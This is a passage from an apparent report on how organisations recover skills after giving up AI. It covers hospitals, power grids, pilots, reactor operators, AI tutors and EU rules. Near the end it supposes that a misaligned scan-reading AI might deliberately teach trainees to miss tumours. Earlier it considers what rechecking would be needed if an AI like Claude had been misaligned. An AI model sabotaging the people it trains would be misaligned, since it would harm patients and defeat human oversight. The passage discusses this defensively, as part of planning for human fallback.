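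A model's past work also remains after the model is removed. Frimpong points out that an AI's classifications and scores often stay in an organisation's records, where people treat them as facts. If Claude had been misaligned, analysts would have had to recheck the summaries it had already written, and a new AI that used those summaries could have repeated any errors in them.

### Accountants who lost their software

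Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm where people had to take back work that had been automated. For more than a decade, its accountants had relied on software to manage fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, and to calculate depreciation, the amount by which an asset loses value each year. A €100,000 machine with a ten-year life might simply depreciate by €10,000 a year, but the calculation gets harder if the company upgrades the machine or sells it early.

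When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do once-routine tasks. They relearned them by doing more of the work by hand. In a later paper on an accounting firm, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how neither staff nor managers may notice such a loss while the automation is working.

The accountants had to work to regain their skills, as Frimpong would expect, but they succeeded. They still had their professional training, and textbooks explain depreciation in full, so they had much less to rediscover than the engineers who remade Fogbank. The study covered only one firm and did not test the accountants' skills before the software arrived, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost or how typical they were.

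### Hospitals on paper and a power grid worked by hand

Cyberattacks have forced much faster returns to manual work. On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The service shut down its computers nationwide, and staff went back to pen and paper. Appointments fell by as much as 80% in some areas. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service took until September to restore nearly all its systems.

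Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals, discovered a similar attack on 8 May 2024 and had its electronic records back by 14 June. In the meantime, some of its hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. Nurses and doctors told KFF Health News and NPR about late or missing test results and medication mistakes. Hospitals had procedures for working on paper, but many younger nurses had never used them for a whole shift.

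These hospitals lost access to their records and communications, but their staff still knew how to diagnose and treat patients. The attacks are therefore poor evidence about skill loss, but they do show that skilled people can struggle without their usual tools and routines, as when a doctor cannot see last month's scan.

Hospitals could also postpone work because they expected their computers to return. Suppose a hospital manages 60% of its usual work for five weeks. It builds up a backlog of two weeks' work, which it can clear in 20 weeks by doing 10% more work than usual. If the system never returned and the hospital could not get above 60%, the backlog would keep growing.

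On 23 December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to some 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to everyone within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so restoring remote control took months, and people had to operate some substations on site in the meantime.

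The crews succeeded because they still had the switches and knew how to use them. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American grid systems had no manual backup, so a similar attack could cause a longer blackout in the United States, even though the equipment there was more modern.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to measure what programmers produced without ChatGPT. Their first analysis covered more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

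Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and has different results. After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The larger study is the better guide, and its results do not support the idea that programmers were helpless without ChatGPT.

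We can learn little about long dependence from Italy's ChatGPT ban, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. The ban was also easy to evade. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some of those who seemed to manage without ChatGPT were probably still using it. Other AI programming assistants also remained legal.

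### Companies that brought people back

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. But Klarna kept the assistant, and by late 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 agents.

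In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs because an AI voice system was reducing calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. About a month later, in August, the bank admitted that it still needed the workers, apologised and let them keep their jobs. It had little to rebuild because the people who knew the work were still there.

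Both companies' experiences are evidence that a company can revert without a large penalty even if its competitors don't, at least in customer service, where a bad experience can drive customers away. But both companies kept using AI and only reduced the amount of work they gave it, which is easier than doing all the work without it.

Regulators can also force a partial withdrawal. Fortune reported that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept running on city streets, so passengers could take a slower trip or find a car with a driver. Limiting a system to the places where it works well can be much less disruptive than withdrawing it entirely, if regulators can tell where those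 places are.

### The cases compared

| Case | Notice given | Surviving fallback | Time to recover | Performance lost | Who or what took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2026 | Six months, later extended | Rival AI models, some manual tools | About 7 months to finish the switch | Disputed | Other AI models |
| Accounting firm | Firm's own decision | Trained accountants | Gradual, no firm figure | Routine tasks forgotten | People |
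| Irish health service, 2021 | None | Clinicians, paper | About 4 months for nearly all systems | Up to 80% of appointments in some areas | People, until the computers returned |
| Ascension, 2024 | None | Clinicians, paper | About 5 weeks for electronic records | Delays, medication errors | People, until the computers returned |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | None | Manual switches, crews | Up to 6 hours for power, months for remote control | Power to about 225,000 customers | People, until remote control returned |
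| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | Almost none | Programmers' skills, other AI tools | Days in the first study | Some routine output by experienced programmers | People, other AI tools and evasion of the ban |
| Klarna, 2025 | Company's own decision | Agents it could recruit | Gradual | Quality had fallen before the return | People alongside the AI |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Company's own decision | Staff who had not left | About a month | Little known | People alongside the AI |
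| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | None | City streets, human drivers | No freeway service by mid-November | Slower trips | The same cars on other roads, or human drivers |

A working fallback helped more than a long notice period. Ukraine's engineers had no warning and restored power the same day, while the Pentagon had six months' notice and needed seven. The tasks were very different, so the times are not directly comparable, but the Ukrainian crews could start at once with equipment they already knew. The Pentagon used its notice period to install other models, but notice is most useful when an organisation uses it to prepare people to take over.

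Nearly all these organisations still had people who knew the work, or expected the system to come back. The nurses and engineers only had to work without the computers until someone repaired them, and Klarna could hire from a large pool of people with customer service experience. The accountants came closest to returning permanently to unaided work after their skills had long gone unused, but their task was narrow and they had learned their profession before they needed to do it unaided.

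None of these cases involves a workforce that had trained entirely with AI and then had to work without it permanently. A breast-screening service would face this if it lost its AI after the last readers who could work without it had retired. It could not count on recovering as quickly as the bank that cancelled 45 redundancies, or even as quickly as the accountants did.

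## How fast people and societies relearn a lost skill

How long it takes to relearn a skill depends mostly on who still has it. A former expert may need only a refresher course, while a beginner needs a teacher. If no experts are left, people have to work the skill out again. Studies of how quickly unused skills fade don't show how long relearning takes, because recovery can be much faster than the original learning.

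### Former experts

Psychologists measure how much faster people learn something the second time, and call the difference "savings". If someone needs 25 repetitions to memorise a list and 20 to relearn it later, the savings are 20%. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, having memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables and relearned them up to 31 days later.

Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. Dros was the only subject and spent 70 hours on it. After one day, relearning took Ebbinghaus 34% less time than the original learning, and Dros 32% less. After 31 days, the saving was still 21% for Ebbinghaus but only 4% for Dros. Two people in an earlier German replication saved 26% and 20% after 31 days, so Dros's result is probably unusually low.

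If professional skills faded like nonsense syllables, with savings of 20%, a radiologist would need four years to relearn what first took five years of specialist training. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that, in theory, savings do not depend on how well someone first learned the material. An expert's advantage might instead come from practice spread over many years and from connected knowledge, where remembering one part helps with the rest. The accountants who lost their software had both, and they relearned their old tasks by doing them.

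People can refresh a simple physical skill very quickly. In a 2009 study by Niles and colleagues, staff in a children's intensive care unit practised chest compressions on a manikin with automatic feedback. Of the 20 staff the researchers timed, the ten who had practised at least twice a month typically took 21 seconds to reach the required standard, and the ten who had practised less often typically took 67 seconds. But none of them had been away from the skill for years, and similar measurements are much harder to find for complex judgements such as reading a scan.

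### Shipyards with too few teachers

American shipyards had to train huge numbers of beginners during the Second World War. They built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. The first ones took more than a million hours of labour each, but by the end of 1943 the average was below half a million.

Economists used to treat this as a classic example of people getting better with experience. In 2001 Peter Thompson showed that the yards had also invested heavily in cranes and other equipment, which explained perhaps half of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to learning. Quality also fell as the yards worked faster, but this explained much less of the gain. Some hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two, partly because the steel became brittle in cold water.

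Very few of the workers had built ships before. By early 1941 yards were short of shipfitters, ship carpenters and loftsmen. Loftsmen draw the parts of a hull at full size so that others can cut the steel. At one point public employment offices could fill fewer than 2% of the vacancies for loftsmen, according to the wartime government booklet *Ships for Freedom*.

The yards could not have trained so many people through ordinary apprenticeships. *The BNY in the Inter-War Era Labor History*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, recounts that shipbuilders made jobs simpler to learn and accepted less qualified applicants. The yards in South Portland, Maine, started with some experienced staff from a nearby shipbuilder and put recruits through 30-day courses, according to the Historical Marker Project. Still, *Time* reported during the war that beginners stood around waiting for instructions because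 there were too few foremen, and that many skilled workers had to teach.

Once the Liberty shipyards had learned to build ships quickly, they seem to have lost little of that skill. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated that they forgot much more slowly than earlier studies had found, and may not have forgotten at all. Much of the know-how may have been in the yards' equipment and procedures, so it remained when workers left.

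A profession that has to give up AI could also divide its work into smaller jobs. In Britain, specially trained radiographers, who are not doctors, already read some screening mammograms, so a screening service could train new readers without putting all of them through a radiologist's full course. But dividing the work works less well when the hard part is a single judgement, such as whether a faint shadow is cancer.

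### Cuba's return to oxen

Cuba had to revive an old way of farming nationwide after the Soviet Union, which had supplied most of its oil, collapsed in 1991. There was too little fuel for tractors, so the government encouraged farmers to use draught animals again (Gulf Today, 2019). The estimated number of working oxen rose from about 160,000 in 1990 to nearly twice that by the end of the decade. Reliable figures for how many ox drivers Cuba trained are harder to find.

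The skill had never died out. Many small farmers still ploughed with oxen, especially the tobacco growers of Pinar del Río in the west, so they could teach the others. The supply of oxen was probably a tighter limit than the supply of teachers, because a young ox needs several years to grow and months of training before it can do heavy work. Farmers also needed yokes, ploughs and blacksmiths.

Food production fell steeply in the meantime. The sugar harvest dropped from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to about 4 million in 1993, and by common estimates the average Cuban's daily food supply fell from roughly 2,900 calories to 1,900. The loss of tractors explains only part of this, because Cuba also lost most of its imported fertiliser, pesticides and animal feed. The recovery lasted until the late 1990s, and oxen did most of the heavy farm work during that time, according to Cuba Journal.

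Cuba has needed its oxen again since then. During a fuel shortage in 2019, the district of Los Palacios had 780 pairs, which was not enough. *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (CiberCuba, May 2026) reported another return to animal power, with rice production down to 36% of its 2018 level. Cuban farmers still know how to work with oxen, but that knowledge has not kept output up. Similarly, a hospital with a few competent readers could keep part of its screening programme going but might be unable to invite every woman on time.

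### When surviving experts become the limit

The number of remaining experts matters little at first, because each can teach several people. Once most of them have retired, the shortage of teachers can suddenly become the main obstacle to relearning the skill.

Suppose a profession needs 600 people, who each work for 30 years, so 20 retire every year. It stops training anyone when AI takes over part of the work, and some years later it has to give up the AI. Training takes five years, and each expert can teach two learners at a time. For simplicity, assume that the remaining experts are still in practice and that nobody retires until their learners have finished.

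| Years without new trainees | Experts left | Learners they can teach at once | Years to get back to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 800 | 5 |
| 18 | 240 | 480 | 5 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | 10 |
| 25 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 28 | 40 | 80 | 15 |
| 29 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

If *E* experts remain, they can train 2*E* people in five years, while 100 of the experts reach retirement. The profession then has 3*E* − 100 members, so it must start with at least 234 experts to get back to 600 in one round of training. It has that many for about 18 years. After that, some of the new experts have to teach a second group, and the recovery takes twice as long. If each expert could teach only one learner at a time, a second round would become necessary after about 12 years.

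The example is optimistic, because the experts who teach would also have to do the profession's ordinary work. With 100 experts left, a screening service could read at most a sixth of its usual images, even if nobody taught. The experts might also need a refresher before they could teach. In the table, a profession that waits 18 years recovers as fast as one that waits ten, so managers would have had little warning.

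### When nobody is left to teach

There is very little evidence about recovering a skill that nobody has. The United States did remake Fogbank, but it still had some of the original experts and records. A better example is Damascus steel, which smiths once used for patterned sword blades but had stopped making by the nineteenth century. In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray produced blades with a very similar pattern and found that tiny amounts of vanadium in the iron were important. Like Fogbank's makers, the smiths had probably depended on an impurity without knowing it.

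Verhoeven and Pendray started with old blades to compare with their own, and Pendray was already an expert smith. Similarly, if everyone who could read mammograms without AI had retired, hospitals would still have textbooks and doctors who understood anatomy and could read other kinds of scan. These advantages should make recovery possible, but we can't infer from them how long it would take.

This evidence is too thin to test the claim by Park, Kim and Han that relearning almost stops when a society's skill is close to zero. A test would need several groups that tried to rebuild the same skill without a teacher, including groups that failed.

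### Whether AI tutors could speed this up

An AI tutor could help by letting each expert supervise more learners. If each expert in the example could manage four learners instead of two, one round of training would be enough if retraining began up to 23 years after training stopped, rather than about 18. If AI halved the length of training, every recovery time in the table would halve, except where no experts remained.

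Some of the evidence for AI tutors is encouraging. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), students got an hour of help with questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, and then took a test without help. Students with an AI tutor improved about as much as those with an expert human tutor, and by about 6 percentage points more than those with no tutor. The result was clearer for mathematics than for verbal questions. But an hour of preparation for a written test is very different from years of professional training.

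Trials in real classes during the past two years have had mixed results, but scores rose in at least two. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors build AI practice questions, tutors and role-playing exercises for their own classes. Among 7,200 students in courses such as statistics and data analysis, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).

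By contrast, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access to an AI tutor at the University of Maryland lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when comparing sections of the same course. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance.

The Maryland result is hard to attribute to the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access used it. If the tutor affected only its users, an average drop of 0.29 standard deviations among all students with access would mean that users lost nearly 2 standard deviations on average, which is implausible. Access might have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups may have differed by chance, since there were only 30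 instructors. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students instead of answering them directly, so the trial is a poor test of guided tutoring.

Students in Tennessee also made little use of an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools there, using a tutor designed to give hints without the answer. The typical student wrote to the tutor in just 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Mathematics scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as the same practice website achieves without AI.

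These trials suggest that AI tutoring works best when teachers build it into their lessons. Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contribution in Sierra Leone essential, and Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their students. The instructors in that trial may also have improved their courses by spending more time on them, so AI may not account for all of the gain. AI tutors look more useful for helping a few experts teach more people than for replacing the last experts. Adults retraining for a job would probably use a tutor more than reluctant schoolchildren do, but none of these trials tested professionals or people relearning an old skill.

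The tutor may also be the system that people are trying to stop using. If a hospital gave up its AI reader because the vendor had raised the price, it could train staff with another company's tutor or with a model run on its own computers. The cheapest tutor in the GRE experiment cost about 7 cents a session and used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep.

A hospital that suspected its scan-reading AI of being misaligned could not safely let it train the people who would replace it. The AI might deliberately teach them to miss certain tumours, and an AI tutor from another vendor might have the same faults. Trainees would need to check what they had learned against biopsies and later diagnoses, and ideally their teacher would be someone who learned to read scans before the AI arrived.

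## Programmes that keep human competence in reserve

An organisation that keeps a skill in use doesn't have to relearn it later. Some industries require a minimum amount of recent practice, although many of their rules are vague about whether the practice has to be unaided. Other programmes give experts substitute work or repeat a whole project at fixed intervals.

### Reactor operators and airline pilots

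Federal rules require American nuclear reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*). That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a qualified operator, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming.

An operator could spend all those hours watching a plant run normally, so the rules also require an operating test every year and regular written examinations. Operators must also practise responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and to a faulty automatic control system at least every two years. They can do this on a simulator that closely matches their own plant. This combination is close to what Bainbridge recommended in 1983.

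Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, and those done in an approved simulator count, according to eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*. A pilot who falls short has to make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Relief pilots on international flights routinely regain their landing currency in a simulator, as FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains.

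The airline rule doesn't explicitly require the pilot to fly by hand, whereas captains of smaller charter aircraft must have made their takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls" (eCFR, *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*). In October 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed criteria for certifying an automated takeoff system on an Embraer passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). If such systems spread, a count of takeoffs will be an even weaker measure of a pilot's skill.

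The minimum of three landings in 90 days is also very low. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who had been landing about three times as often, and some of them still fell short of licensing standards. An airline therefore can't assume that pilots who meet the minimum are ready to take over from the autopilot.

Breast screening also has minimum practice levels. American rules require radiologists to interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years, while British guidance sets a minimum of 5,000 a year, more than ten times the American rate. Such a large difference suggests that nobody knows how much practice is enough. The American rules don't require radiologists to read the images without AI.

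### Thirteen years of advice on hand flying

The FAA has known for years that landings alone may not keep pilots in practice. In January 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors, it encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand (*Manual Flight Operations*, 2013).

Three years later, the FAA still didn't know whether airlines had followed its advice, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers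 said its pilots rarely or never flew.

Even formal tests didn't necessarily measure unaided skill. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes.

The FAA replied that its 2013 training rule would help. From 2019 the rule required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly arrivals and departures by hand, recover from stalls and cope with false airspeed readings. The auditors considered the matter unresolved because the FAA had not explained how it knew that these exercises would be enough.

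The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to have pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. It also recommends testing them with surprises, because well-known exercises may not measure their real skill. But the guidance is voluntary, and it advises against quotas such as ten hours of hand flying a month unless scientific evidence supports the number. That objection is fair, but an airline without a quota needs another way to tell whether its pilots practise enough.

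The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise flying manually on commercial flights. Its recommendations are also voluntary. Some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

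A small international survey suggests that some airlines still lack the information the auditors wanted. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of about 23 airlines admitted having limited knowledge of their pilots' manual skills. Respondents also said that pilots avoid hand flying because the airline's monitoring software might flag their deviations. Collecting more data could therefore reduce practice if pilots expect managers to use it against them. An airline could reduce this risk by recording how often pilots fly by hand without judging their precision, which it could test separately in a simulator.

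### Nuclear weapons designers and shrine carpenters

When the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons designers lost their main way of checking their judgement. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, which began in the mid-1990s, they run simulations, examine ageing warheads and carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories report whether the warheads are still safe and reliable and whether a test is needed. In 2015 Congress added a programme to exercise the skills for designing new weapons and pass them on to younger staff.

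The designers stay in practice by doing useful work, which is easier to justify to a budget committee than training alone. The programme is still expensive. Congress provided about $19 billion for nuclear weapons work in 2024, although much of this pays for production and maintenance that would be necessary anyway. Without explosive tests, nobody can be sure how designers trained since 1992 compare with their predecessors. The programme also preserves only the skills it covers, and it was already running when the government found it had to relearn how to make Fogbank.

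The Ise shrine in Japan is a much older example. Carpenters rebuild its main buildings every 20 years on a plot next to the existing ones, so they can look at the old buildings while they build the new ones. The first rebuilding was in 690 and the 62nd in 2013. A carpenter who helps at 25 can take a leading role at 45 and advise at 65, so each generation learns from people who have done the job before. The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen, which came from donations and the shrine's own funds.

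Rebuilding at Ise stopped for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but carpenters later resumed it. They had probably kept many of the necessary skills through other woodwork. The gap makes Ise weaker evidence that a craft needs unbroken repetition, though it is hard to know how closely the later buildings match the earlier ones.

A 20-year cycle would be far too slow to keep a radiologist in practice, but a hospital could still repeat the whole job by running its screening programme without AI for a few days each year. This would reveal missing passwords, displays and procedures that individual reading practice would not.

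### How large a reserve to keep

An organisation also has to decide how much skill to keep in reserve. The 37% margin that Gan and Gan calculate for an organisation with slow training comes from compounding its losses. The organisation needs a capability of 1 to check its work without AI and loses 10% of its capability each period. The AI fails, and new training first helps four periods later. If the organisation starts with exactly 1, its capability falls as follows:

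1 → 0.9 → 0.81 → 0.729

It meets the requirement only in the first period. To still have 1 in the fourth period, after three rounds of losses, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a share *q* of capability survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the organisation needs to start with 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the minimum. If training took ten periods, it would have to start with about 2.58 times the minimum.

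This assumes that no other help arrives. If people already in training add 0.1 each period, they exactly replace what the organisation loses, so it can start with a reserve of 1. Continuous training can therefore reduce the need for a large stock of experts. The reserve can also be smaller if people regain skill by doing the work during the outage, or if the AI returns before the training would have helped.

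An organisation needs less skill if it tolerates more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work needs a capability of 8.31 to catch 90% of errors without AI, but only 4.26 if it accepts them on 20%. A screening service could plan to recall more women for further tests during an outage, so that it could manage with less practised readers. It would need enough staff and equipment for the extra tests, and many more healthy women would wait anxiously for results.

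### What European law asks of overseers and banks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

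Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how human overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. A hospital could appoint a fully trained radiologist as overseer and never give them another scan to read unaided. Regulators could close much of this gap by treating a recent unaided test as part of the necessary competence.

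These requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to those dates in May 2026.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must work out how it would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house, and must test the plan and review it regularly. British regulators expect similar plans for important outsourcing, including plans for a supplier's sudden failure.

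Exit plans mainly prepare a firm to replace one system with another. Bringing a service in-house can mean running similar software on the bank's own computers. A bank could have an excellent plan for changing its loan-approval AI and employ nobody who could assess a loan without AI. A regulator that wanted banks to be able to return to human decisions could require staff to decide a sample of past loan applications without AI as part of testing the exit plan.

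### What the programmes measure and who pays

Most of these programmes count activity or check qualifications, and few test whether people could do the whole job unaided.

| Programme | What it requires | Test of unaided performance | Who pays | Whether competitors must do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Hours on shift, emergency practice, annual test | Partly, through simulated faults | Power companies | Yes, at all American nuclear plants |
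| Airline landings | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | No, unless the pilot falls short | Airlines | Yes, for American airlines |
| Hand flying on ordinary flights | Nothing binding | No | Airlines that choose to allow it | No |
| Stockpile stewardship | Continuing technical work, annual assessment | Limited without explosive tests | Taxpayers | No |
| Ise shrine | Complete rebuilding every 20 years | Yes, the finished buildings | Shrine and donors | Not applicable |
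| EU AI Act | Competent and trained overseers | No | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Yes, in the EU |
| EU exit plans | Tested plans for leaving a supplier | No | Financial firms | Yes, in the EU |

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours. If real errors are too rare for a test, the organisation can plant known ones. It can also test the AI on the same cases, which may reveal a drop in the AI's accuracy before anyone notices a failure.

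Companies left to themselves are likely to keep too little human skill, because other people suffer much of the harm when it runs out. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation that bears all the harm from its errors keeps enough skill to catch 50% of them when its AI first fails, while one that bears only 30% of the harm keeps enough to catch 23%.

A rule that requires practice of every competitor also removes the disadvantage of being the only one to pay for it. The reactor and landing rules do this within the United States. Airlines also compete across borders, and the natural body to set a common standard for them is ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. A paper submitted to its assembly in 2019 proposed considering whether pilots' manual flying needed new standards. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group has since found many pilots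 too reliant on automation.

### When an inferior method is worth preserving

The most serious objection to practice floors is that they make people use a worse method. Suppose a service screens 100,000 women, 700 of whom have cancer, and gains as much from AI as radiologists did in the Swedish screening trial. If it read 5% of the scans without AI so that staff could practise, it would find about two fewer cancers. The women whose cancers it missed would have good reason to ask why the hospital had used their scans for training.

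The hospital can avoid most of this harm by having radiologists read scans before they see the AI's answer. The extra time may be modest. In Norway, keeping a tenth of the screening readings as unaided practice would take about 0.65 person-years. Each of the country's readers would then do roughly 520 readings a year, slightly more than the American minimum but far below the British one. But radiologists might try less hard if they knew the AI would catch their mistakes, so the hospital would still need to test them occasionally without it.

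Pilots can practise in a simulator without putting passengers at risk, but simulators are more forgiving than real flights. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, argues that pilots also need to practise on real flights to build confidence. EASA's caution is understandable, because passengers bear any added risk. Letting pilots fly by hand in good weather and light traffic is a reasonable compromise, though it won't prepare them for an autopilot failure in a storm.

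Practising every delegated task would take a great deal of time. In the simulations by Park, Kim and Han, average skill was well below their threshold for resilience even when a fifth of the time was spent working without AI. A little practice in every task might preserve almost no skill, much as a few hours of celestial navigation probably won't prepare a naval officer to use it at sea.

Organisations can instead choose the functions that most need a human fallback. Gan and Gan note that the reserve can be small or even zero if the work can safely wait, if outside experts can arrive in time, or if another reliable check is available. A company can probably wait a week for its depreciation figures, but one running an electricity grid can't wait for an operator to retrain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* classifies tasks by how serious a failure would be, how hard the result is to check and whether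 its effects can be undone. Those criteria would be a sensible starting point, though the time it takes to train a replacement should count too.

If the worry is misalignment, having a second AI as a backup is a poor reason to leave a function out of a programme that keeps human skills in reserve, because the backup may be misaligned in the same way. Breast screening probably belongs in such a programme even though a scan can wait a few weeks, because training new radiologists takes years.
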